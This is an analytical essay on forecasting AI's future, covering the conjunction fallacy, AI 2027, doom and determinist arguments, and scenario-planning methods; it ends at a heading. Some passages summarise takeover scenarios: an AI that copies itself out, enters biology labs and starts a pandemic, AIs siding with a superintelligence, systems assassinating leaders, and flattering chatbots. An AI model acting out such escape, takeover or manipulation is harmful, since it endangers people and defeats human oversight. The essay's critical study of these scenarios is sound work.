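There is good evidence that added details can make a claim feel more likely. The probability of two things both happening can't be higher than the probability of either one alone, but Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The second statement felt more likely because the added detail fitted Linda's description.

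Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at an international congress on forecasting. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, so adding an invasion made the suspension seem more than three times as likely.

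The analysts probably judged a suspension of relations more likely when it was paired with an invasion because the invasion gives it a cause. Some people explain the Linda result by saying that readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That kind of reading can't explain the analysts' result. As the post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could have read the shorter one as a suspension without an invasion.

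AI 2027 gives many of its events causes that make them easier to believe. For example, the prediction that the United States will cut corners on AI safety in 2027 is much easier to believe once China has stolen the best model and is only a few months behind. But the prediction with the theft can't be more probable than the prediction alone, which would also come true if an American company cut corners because of a domestic competitor or to save money.

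A story quickly becomes less likely as it gains steps. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds each step likely may finish the story thinking that it will probably come true.

The usual reply is that the steps aren't independent. If AI research speeds up sharply, automated coding, a worried government and an attempted theft all become more likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a sharp speed-up, and each step has a 95% chance if it happens and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but the chance that all ten happen rises to 45%.

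This reply holds only if the 80% is the chance of each step taken by itself. An author who writes period by period naturally estimates how likely the next step is given everything that has already happened in the story. If that estimate is 80% each time, the chance of the whole scenario is 11% however closely the steps are connected, because the 80% already takes the connections into account. Someone who defends a scenario by pointing to correlation should therefore say which of the two probabilities she means.

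Correlation also can't make a story more probable than its least likely part. If Lifland gave the goals the AI ends up with a 10% or 20% chance, the race ending as written had at most that chance, even before counting the date, the theft or the vote. In that ending the AI exterminates humanity in 2030, but Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote it.

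Detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is, and readers can partly correct for this by counting. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people judged a more detailed description to be more likely than a less detailed one when asked how many out of 100 people fit each. A reader of AI 2027 could imagine 100 futures that start from April 2025 and estimate in how many of them China steals a leading model by early 2027, then in how many of those the theft speeds up a race. The second number can't be larger than the first, and each further event can only lower the count or leave it unchanged.

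That calculation is about the whole story, but most people who use a scenario need only part of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the war games in which the American military plays out a conflict over Taiwan, which aren't considered failures if no war comes that year. A security team at an AI company can use the theft in AI 2027 to test whether it would notice someone copying its model. It hardly matters for that test whether the thief is China or a criminal gang, or whether the year is 2027 or 2029. Someone deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate does need to know about dates, and would learn more from Kokotajlo's full distribution than from his story.

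## Arguments that the outcome does not depend on the path

Some writers decline to give dates or describe a likely course of events, but still claim to know where AI is heading. If they are right, the disagreements between surveys, models and scenarios matter much less, because every path leads to the same outcome.

A forecast of an outcome can be sound even if the path to it is unknown. Nobody can predict the shapes an ice cube will take as it melts on a warm kitchen table, but it's easy to predict that it will be a puddle by evening, because heat flows into the ice whatever its shape. To make the same kind of forecast about AI, a writer has to identify what would lead to the predicted outcome whatever path AI development takes.

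### The easy call

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest claim of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls, and consider the date of dangerous AI a hard one. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. He warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but couldn't have said that the first test was six years away.

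They think the ending is an easy call. Another page of the supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, compares superintelligent AI to the chess program Stockfish. Someone playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. Chess ratings show how safe that prediction is. Against an opponent rated *D* points higher, a player's expected score per game is

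1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a beginner rated 1,000 should score about one point in 2.4 million games against an engine rated 3,550. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, but the beginner would almost certainly lose.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts a single outcome if a condition is met. It says that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The book also says that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Taken literally, that would make a ban pointless, yet Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to stop the research. The sentence makes more sense as a tendency, that companies will build superintelligence unless somebody stops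 them. So even on their view the path matters a great deal, because it determines whether anyone builds superintelligence with such techniques and so little understanding.

The chess analogy is also incomplete, because everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to checkmate its opponent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can choose or foresee what a superintelligence will want. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and they ended up craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies that train AI to be helpful may similarly get an AI with strange goals of its own. To predict the outcome without knowing those goals, they need a further premise, that almost any goals would lead the AI to kill people. They argue that keeping people alive is very unlikely to be the most efficient way to achieve strange goals.

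Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggest that it may be impossible to predict the actions of a more intelligent system, in which case nobody can predict the results of AGI either. This conclusion doesn't follow automatically, since people can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. But they can do so because they know its goal and have seen it play thousands of games, and they have neither advantage with a superintelligence.

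Chess players also start with equal pieces. If the engine had only a king and three pawns against a full set, a decent club player would beat it. Kraus similarly writes of AI that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI steals a copy of itself, gets into biology labs and starts a pandemic. Companies could make each of those steps harder and use other AIs to watch the AI.

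Sometimes the weaker side can hold out. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which an engine recommended a line that left it two pawns ahead. The other side had a fortress, a defensive set-up that can't be broken, so the game was a draw.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would find strategies nobody has thought of, and that the other AIs might join it because humans couldn't control them either. They compare the conflict to cavalry from 1825 meeting a modern army, which assumes an enormous gap in ability by the time the conflict begins.

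*More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book, argues that the book's near-certainty depends on such a gap opening suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence, but if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems. Collier originally said the argument required a runaway intelligence explosion. She withdrew that wording in a reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review, but still holds that the book needs a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it. In the LessWrong discussion of the review, a reader objected that the AI in the book's story puts off improving itself because it can't yet make sure that a smarter version would share its goals.

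The danger exists even without a sudden jump in capability, because some AI will be the first that could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody can safely rehearse that conflict. But near-certainty of disaster requires something like a jump. Otherwise, developers will have practised on AIs that were almost as capable, and some of what they learned might still apply.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thinks the case for this forecast depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would win, and what people do before such an AI exists. If the pessimistic answer to each question has a 90% chance, given pessimistic answers to the earlier ones, the combined chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. Reaching 99.5% would require about 99.8% on each question.

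A 73% chance of extinction would still be an emergency. *The statement IABIED is true*, another LessWrong post, argues that any risk that isn't negligible justifies extraordinary precautions, even if it is far below 99%. This defends the policy well, but it gives up the claim that the outcome is easy to predict. A commenter under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly points out that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin.

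If the prediction came true, nobody would be left to score it, so people have to judge it by what it implies about weaker systems. Collier thinks the evidence so far is mixed at best. Chatbots that flatter their users into dependence are harmful, but the motive is hardly alien, since flattery keeps people using the product. Yudkowsky and Soares use the odd behaviour of today's systems as evidence in their book, so they would have to give up that evidence if they answered that these systems are too weak for us to learn anything about superintelligence from them.

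### A stream running into a valley

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that governments will stop the development of superintelligence. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that no government can do so for long. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

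Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence concerns inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If inventions appear this soon after they become possible, it makes little difference whether any particular inventor goes ahead.

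This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but much weaker evidence about whole societies. Bell and Gray worked in the same country and were both trying to improve the telegraph, so their near-tie can't show what would have happened if the United States had banned telephones.

Barnett and colleagues have a better example for societies. The Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet the Spanish found irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and a professional army when they arrived. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Historians often blame the lack of draught animals, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. He also notes that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand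 years. These cases count against Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, but less so against the weaker claim that very useful technologies spread eventually.

Barnett and colleagues know that people have restrained some technologies, and they have an explanation for each case.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | Explanation by Barnett and colleagues |
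|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The United States regulated it heavily, and construction of new plants nearly stopped | Coal, gas, oil and hydropower were good substitutes |
| Human cloning | Countries stopped it worldwide | Any advantage would take decades or centuries to appear |
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports in the early 19th century | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Strong encryption | The United States treated it as a munition in the 1990s | It spread over the internet, and the controls collapsed within five years |
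| Nuclear weapons | Governments tried to limit their spread | No substitute comes close, so many countries built them |

Their rule is that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide. Drago calls the rule unfalsifiable because anyone can say afterwards that an abandoned technology must not have been important enough. The rule can be tested only if someone estimates the advantage before seeing whether people gave the technology up.

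Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues choose as the true test, only partly fit the rule. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, South Africa dismantled the ones it built, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments failed to prevent the invention, but their choices seem to have affected how many countries have the bomb and what they do with it, which are large differences in outcome and not just in timing.

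The answer on cloning weakens the theory as a forecast. Barnett and colleagues say that one human generation is too short to show whether people can resist a technology. They think AI offers much faster rewards, so they would presumably allow less time for it, but they don't say how much. They also accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Their theory might therefore be consistent with a thirty-year halt to AI research, which would matter a great deal to people alive today.

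People can also choose to develop substitutes. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. He hopes people will do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues answer that such tools will lose out to full automation in the long run. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. This is a strong reason to expect pressure towards full automation. Whether that pressure leads to full automation depends partly on how well people coordinate. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that people will get better at coordinating.

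Delay might also have permanent effects. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that advanced technology could let people live indefinitely and fix their own values for good. If so, whoever holds power when that technology arrives could shape everything that follows, so whether it came in 2030 or 2060 would matter a lot.

Even if full automation were certain, its consequences would still be uncertain. Barnett and colleagues expect medical cures, longer lives and great wealth. *Water Above the Ocean*, a critique by a writer who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, says they offer no evidence for these predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction from much the same technology, so at least one of these two confident forecasts is wrong.

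### The speed of institutions

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it. According to a summary by the technology publisher O'Reilly, they think even true AGI would take decades to spread fully through the economy, because companies would have to connect it to old systems, train staff, satisfy regulators, keep it secure and fit it into work that is messier than demonstrations suggest.

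On this view, the date of AGI matters much less than most forecasters assume. An economy that needs thirty years to reorganise will look similar in 2035 whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2032.

The claim describes a tendency for AI to change the economy slowly as long as it has to pass through existing institutions. The history of electricity in American factories supports it, but whether the change takes decades depends on how quickly firms reorganise around AI. If a tenth of the firms that haven't yet reorganised do so each year, half will have done it after about 7 years and 90% after 22. If a quarter of the remaining firms do it each year, those times fall to about 2 and 8 years, even though institutions still set the speed.

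That rate could rise if AI does much of the work of installing itself, such as rewriting old software and training staff, or if new firms built around AI take customers from those that are slow to change. It could also rise if governments drop licensing and liability rules because they fear falling behind another country, so the forecast partly depends on political choices.

Some effects of AI don't depend on adoption across the wider economy. Anthropic can speed up its own research by changing only its own practices, and a criminal can use AI in a cyberattack on a hospital that hasn't adopted it. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with slow adoption elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most workplaces even if the AI Futures Project is right about an SAR in 2027.

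According to O'Reilly, slow diffusion looks more likely if company projects stall at the pilot stage, AI keeps needing human supervision, and success in coding doesn't carry over to medicine or law. Heavy job losses across several industries or robots that can handle unfamiliar places would count against it. O'Reilly expects a mixture, with something like AGI for coding and text while physical work changes slowly.

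O'Reilly also warns that companies tend to adopt technology gradually and then suddenly, so a few years of slow adoption wouldn't show whether the transition will be fast or slow.

### Counting the ways it could go

Arguments about AI often get stuck on one scenario. For example, one person describes an AI that starts a pandemic, another objects that the laboratory would notice, and they end up debating laboratory security. Some people therefore propose asking what share of all plausible futures ends well.

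Arguments that the outcome does not depend on the path have the advantage of not relying on any single scenario. If a hundred different routes lead to disaster, refuting one barely reduces the risk, and one believable happy ending is little evidence that the world is safe. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, an older post on forecasting AI, suggests asking whether each possibility is allowed or prohibited instead of asking what will happen.

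But the share depends on how people count. Suppose someone lists four futures: nobody builds superintelligence, somebody builds it and it follows instructions, it escapes control, or a small group uses it to seize power. She can divide the same possibilities more finely in different ways:

| How she lists the futures | Good | Bad | Share that ends badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 2 | 2 | 50% |
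| Escape split into theft, sabotage and a military accident | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| "Nobody builds it" split into a treaty, a technical dead end and a lack of money | 4 | 2 | 33% |

The share changes from one row to the next because she gives every item on the list the same weight, not because she has learned anything about AI. Philosophers call this practice the principle of indifference. It works for a shuffled pack of cards, because shuffling gives each card the same chance of ending up on top, but no similar process makes the futures of AI equally likely. The older post says that the outcomes on a hundred planets in roughly our situation would be better evidence than any imagined story, and those outcomes would provide a share worth quoting. Without them, she has to decide how probable each future is, which is the problem she started with.

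Good outcomes can also be a tiny share of what is possible and still be likely, because people can steer toward them if they know how. Nearly all cars that leave a factory can drive, even though almost any other way of putting their parts together would give something that doesn't move. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence good goals. They may be right, but then their case depends on how hard that is, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

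The share of bad endings is more informative when it hardly changes with the method of counting. If it were at least 90% under every method that both optimists and pessimists considered reasonable, it would be hard to dismiss.

### From a direction to a prediction

To turn any of these arguments into a prediction, its defenders would have to show that the pressure toward one outcome is stronger than anything people are likely to do to resist it.

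To establish their conditional prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares would need evidence that training with present methods almost always produces goals that are deadly to humans, that an AI with such goals would win from the position it actually starts in, and that experience with weaker systems won't help enough. To predict extinction outright, they would also have to claim that no treaty or other restraint will hold, which would undercut their own campaign for a treaty.

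Barnett and colleagues would have to commit to a prediction with a deadline, such as that machines will do nearly all paid work by 2100 even if major governments try to prevent it. They would then need to show that restraint has failed for technologies whose value people had judged beforehand, including ones that the strongest countries jointly wanted to stop.

To forecast what share of office work AI will do without supervision in 2035, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor would need a rate of adoption. They would also need a reason to think that the rate has a ceiling, even when AI helps with its own installation and competitors threaten any firm that waits to adopt it.

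Anyone who argues from the share of possible futures that are good would need optimists and pessimists to agree on how to weight those futures before they see the result.

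## Sets of scenarios for planning

Governments have to set budgets even though optimists and pessimists may never agree on how likely each possible future of AI is. Scenario planners usually test a plan against every scenario in a set without assigning probabilities to them.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn developed the method at RAND in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no past cases from which to estimate how one might start or end. Instead, he wrote out imagined sequences of events and called them "scenarios", a term he borrowed from the film industry. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener did the same for whole societies, starting with a "surprise-free" world in which existing trends continued and then describing variations. Kahn wanted scenarios to show how one event would lead to another and where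 somebody would have to make a decision.

Pierre Wack brought scenarios to the oil company Shell. His team's first set combined uncertainties that managers already knew about, and it didn't help them decide anything. He then began to separate *predetermined elements* from *critical uncertainties*. A predetermined element has already happened, or almost certainly will, but people haven't felt its consequences yet. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will flood the towns downstream within days. A critical uncertainty is an unresolved question whose answer makes a large difference to the plan.

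For each oil-exporting country, Wack's team asked how much oil it had and how much income it could usefully spend. No country had plenty of both, so the ones that could pump more had little reason to. Demand was rising fast, so a supply squeeze was nearly predetermined, though its date and trigger were not. In 1972 the team told managers that oil could stay cheap only if several miracles occurred. The price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack says the exercise helped Shell's managers understand the crisis sooner. This is the method's most famous success, but it is a single case reported by the person who ran the exercise.

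AI has predetermined elements too. In one of the scenarios described below, investors lose interest in AI, but companies still train much larger models in 2026 because they have already paid for the data centres. Whether the larger models will be much better is a critical uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that the regularities linking computing power to ability are observations, not laws of nature.

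### Building a set

In the textbook procedure, planners start from a decision and list whatever could affect it. They include the predetermined elements in every scenario and pick the two most important uncertainties. Crossing two extremes of each uncertainty gives a four-cell grid. The planners write a consistent story for each cell, test their plan against all four stories, and change it where it fails.

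Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, gives an example that combines two uncertainties. AGI could arrive in about 5 years, in about 20, or not within any period that matters to the plan, and making it safe could be easy, moderately hard or very hard, which gives nine scenarios. Considering the two uncertainties together can reveal things that considering them separately would miss. For example, somebody who would generally like AGI to come later might want it sooner if it were easy to make safe, because people would get its benefits earlier.

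The grid quickly becomes unmanageable as planners add uncertainties. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law with 486 combinations, and another study with 14 uncertainties and 15,116,544 combinations. Researchers then use *morphological analysis*, which means discarding the combinations whose values can't occur together.

The UK Government Office for Science describes in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) how its analysts chose five scenarios. They started in 2023 with five uncertainties and two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update keeps five scenarios but adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because AI might be widely used without replacing many workers.

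### Five futures and ten endings

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its scenarios as the result of two questions. The first is whether AI that automates research brings fast progress towards fully autonomous systems, or progress is gradual. The second is whether one dominant actor controls the most advanced AI, or several compete.

Those questions give four cells, but the set has five scenarios. The think tank explains the mismatch only indirectly, through its description of its method, in which the grid came after the scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) calls the two axes useful for seeing how the scenarios relate, but "not precisely defined".

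The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The team then ruled out some pairs of answers. It assumed, for example, that the United States and China wouldn't start an all-out AI race unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. It also dropped combinations in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Those two rules alone reduce the 512 combinations to 288.

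The team grouped what was left into about ten storylines, wrote drafts, and got comments from 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The first drafts of the arms race ended in open conflict, but reviewers thought the two countries might instead settle into a long, hostile stand-off, so the team wrote both endings.

Two of the finished scenarios have gradual progress and three have fast progress. The grid has only two cells for fast progress, so its two axes can't clearly separate all three fast scenarios. The three differ in how governments react. In one, an accident pushes them to cooperate, in another they treat AI as a weapon, and in the third they back their leading companies while AI improves itself. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) similarly built four families of scenarios from two axes, then split one family into three according to the energy sources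 people used. A two-by-two grid is a good way to present a set of scenarios, but planners shouldn't drop an important difference because the grid has no cell for it.

Turning everything into yes or no also hides differences of degree. The think tank counts AI research as automated only if AI can make the whole process at least three times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic, roughly a doubling, would count as a no, and so would a world in which AI gave researchers no help.

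A European health service might use the set if it planned to run its patient administration on one American company's AI agents.

| Scenario | Progress | Endings | What could happen to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | Cheap local models make the contract poor value, or criminals with downloadable AI attack the service |
| Big AI | Gradual | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | The company suspends its services in Europe during a dispute over regulation |
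| Diplomacy | Fast | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | The United States and China stop companies from releasing better models |
| Arms race | Fast | Hot war; Multipolar world | Washington threatens to withdraw American AI from Europe |
| Take-off | Fast | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | AI runs entire organisations, and managers merely approve its recommendations |

The health service might lose access in both Big AI and the arms race, though for different reasons. It could therefore keep a smaller model that it can run on its own computers, and enough staff who still know how to do the work. That fallback is useful whether progress is fast or gradual. Neither the fallback nor any administrative contract would help in Loss of control, where AI systems assassinate political leaders and take over the world.

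A single story is less useful for testing a plan. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, but the story is the same until a committee votes, so a plan that depends on slow progress fails in both.

### Likely futures and wanted ones

Scenario sets look alike even when they serve different purposes. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, varies only the speed of progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for about 30 governments, gives a similar range for the same years. Progress could level off if companies run short of resources such as data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply if AI takes over more of the research. Both documents treat the whole range as plausible,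 and neither gives odds.

*AI Pathways*, published in 2025 by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, is intended to make readers think about which futures are worth pursuing. It describes two pathways. In "Tool AI", people get most of the benefits they hope for from AGI by building powerful systems that assist them and can't act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology and favour the kinds that protect people. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who wrote the report, chose these pathways because people often mention them but rarely work them out. They call each one plausible under certain conditions. Unlike *AI 2040*, the report doesn't recommend a pathway.

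| Set | Scenarios | Probabilities | Likely or desired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with 10 endings | Considered and rejected | Plausible, chosen for policy relevance |
| Government Office for Science | 5 | Outside its scope | Plausible if the British government does nothing new |
| OECD | 4 | None | Plausible speeds of progress |
| International AI Safety Report | A range of 3 | None | Plausible speeds of progress |
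| Foresight Institute | 2 | None, but related forecasting questions | Possible and mostly hopeful |

None of these sets identifies a most likely future. The British set also leaves out any new policy by the British government. This makes sense for a set meant to test that government's policies, because a scenario in which ministers have already solved the problem is no use for finding out what happens if they don't. But it also makes every scenario conditional on the government adopting no new policy, and quoting the set's mass unemployment as an official forecast omits that condition.

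People who publish scenarios without probabilities can still be tempted to make claims about likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that futures without disruption are "unlikely". Its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, goes further, on the grounds that AI transforms society in all the scenarios examined. But the Centre chose those scenarios for their relevance to policy. It says it left out harmless downloadable models for that reason, not because it thought them improbable. The presence of disruption in every chosen scenario is therefore weak evidence that disruption will happen. The Centre's other argument, that today's AI could already change a lot of work as more firms adopt it, is much better and doesn't depend on the scenarios.

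### Should scenarios carry odds?

Climate researchers had the same argument a generation ago. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Its next assessment used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers couldn't judge the danger without knowing whether warming of 5.8 °C was very unlikely or had an even chance of happening. He argued that if the experts wouldn't provide probabilities, other people would make up their own.

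Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists get probabilities by repeating an experiment and counting the results, but emissions depend on what people decide about population, technology and politics, and nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to count the outcomes. They feared that numbers invented by experts would hide how uncertain everyone was.

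Schneider was right about what readers would do. That same summer, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely and published a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. A later set of scenarios included a very high-emissions case that many researchers called "business as usual". *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020) pointed out that this case generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Official odds might also have been wrong, but readers would have known that its authors considered the case extreme.

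Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is also weaker than it first looks, because a probability can express how confident someone is, and people sensibly give odds on elections that will happen only once. The objection is strongest when the reader decides the outcome. If a minister asks how likely her country is to regulate AI, an adviser who answers "30%" has misunderstood that she needs to know what would follow from each choice.

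Planners have a more practical reason to avoid odds. If one scenario is labelled 50% and the others 15% or less, a busy department will probably plan for the first and ignore the rest. Leaving out the odds doesn't always prevent this. Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) against sets of three scenarios, because readers take the middle one as the forecast. Readers could easily make this mistake with the International AI Safety Report's range of slower, unchanged and faster progress.

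Malcolm Murray, one of that report's writers, argues against reducing a set of scenarios to one expected figure. Suppose that AI either is an ordinary technology and the economy grows by 2% a year, or it automates most work and growth reaches 15%. The average is 8.5%, which would not occur in either case. After ten years the economy would be 1.2 times its present size with 2% growth and 4 times with 15%. A finance ministry that planned for 8.5% would expect it to be about 2.3 times its present size. The ministry would have promised far too much if growth was 2%, and would be unprepared for mass unemployment if it was 15%.

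Murray is right about averages, but his argument doesn't count against using probabilities. The ministry could give each case a 50% chance and still keep two separate plans. It would need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on each.

When a set of scenarios gives no probabilities, a remote scenario counts as much as a likely one. Someone who weighted every scenario equally would put the chance of fast progress at 60% using the Centre for Future Generations' set, where three of the five scenarios are fast, but at 20% using the Government Office for Science's set, where progress takes off in only one of the five. The two organisations define fast progress somewhat differently, but most of the gap comes from how many fast scenarios each chose to write.

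Sarma and colleagues mostly side with the planners, advising governments to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios and to stop debating precise probabilities. American planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, would matter enormously and would be hard to handle. Sarma and colleagues also say that plans for harder cases often help in easier ones, and they warn against preparing only for futures that seem comfortable and probable.

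This is good advice for deciding which contingencies deserve a plan, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on each. Even calling a scenario "plausible" implies a rough minimum probability. Convergence Analysis, which generally favours scenarios, concedes that a strategy will rarely work in all of them. Planners must then judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

Planners often don't need precise probabilities. Say the health service's fallback costs €10 million and would save €200 million if the American company withdrew. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of withdrawal is above 5%. Two advisers who put that chance at 15% and 40% can agree to buy it without settling their difference, but if a third says 2%, their disagreement with the third is worth resolving. So planners should first use the scenarios to find where the plan fails, then estimate only the probabilities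 that could change the decision.

### Stories that add up to more than 100%

Writing the scenarios first can distort the estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has long studied how well experts predict politics, tested this in experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the early 1990s he asked specialists on Canada, and experts on other subjects, whether the country would hold together or Quebec would leave over the next five and ten years. He also had them work through more detailed scenarios for each outcome and judge how likely those were. He did the same in a second experiment on the future of Japan.

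After the scenario exercises, people's probabilities added up to more than 100%, even though the possibilities were mutually exclusive and covered everything that could happen. The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were more affected than those who rely on one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters in his studies, but they were more willing to take each new story seriously.

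Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler had measured the underlying effect in *Support Theory* (1994). One group of Stanford students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%. Naming the parts made the whole seem more likely, and scenarios strengthen this effect by giving each part a plot.

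When people's probabilities for a set of scenarios add up to more than 100%, scaling them down doesn't fully fix the problem. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance that AI progress will speed up sharply and 70% that it won't. She then reads three stories in which it does, and gives them 20%, 15% and 10%. She also reads two in which it doesn't, and gives them 45% and 30%. Her total is now 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings it back to 100%, but leaves a sharp speed-up at 37.5%, well above her original 30%, only because somebody wrote more stories about it. She should write down the broad probability before she reads any stories, and then explain any difference. The increase may be justified if a story showed her a cause she had overlooked, but she should go back to 30% if the story was merely vivid.

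J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a different division of labour in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners write the scenarios and list smaller events that would show which one the world is moving towards, and forecasters estimate the chances of those events. The forecasters can be scored because the outcomes are known within a year or two. The Foresight Institute did something similar when it posted milestones from its two pathways as forecasting questions on Metaculus, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments.

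The questions must have different answers in different scenarios. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, AI becomes very good at writing software in all three fast scenarios, so a forecast about coding can't help a government judge whether to expect cooperation or an arms race. A question about whether the United States and China will allow inspections of each other's data centres by 2028 would help much more.

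## Choices that forecasters cannot predict

Whether the United States and China will let each other's inspectors into their data centres by 2028 depends on decisions that neither government has made yet. A forecaster could know everything about today's AI and still not know the answer. Forecasts about AI also depend on decisions, such as whether companies keep training larger models and whether governments let them.

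### Popper's argument

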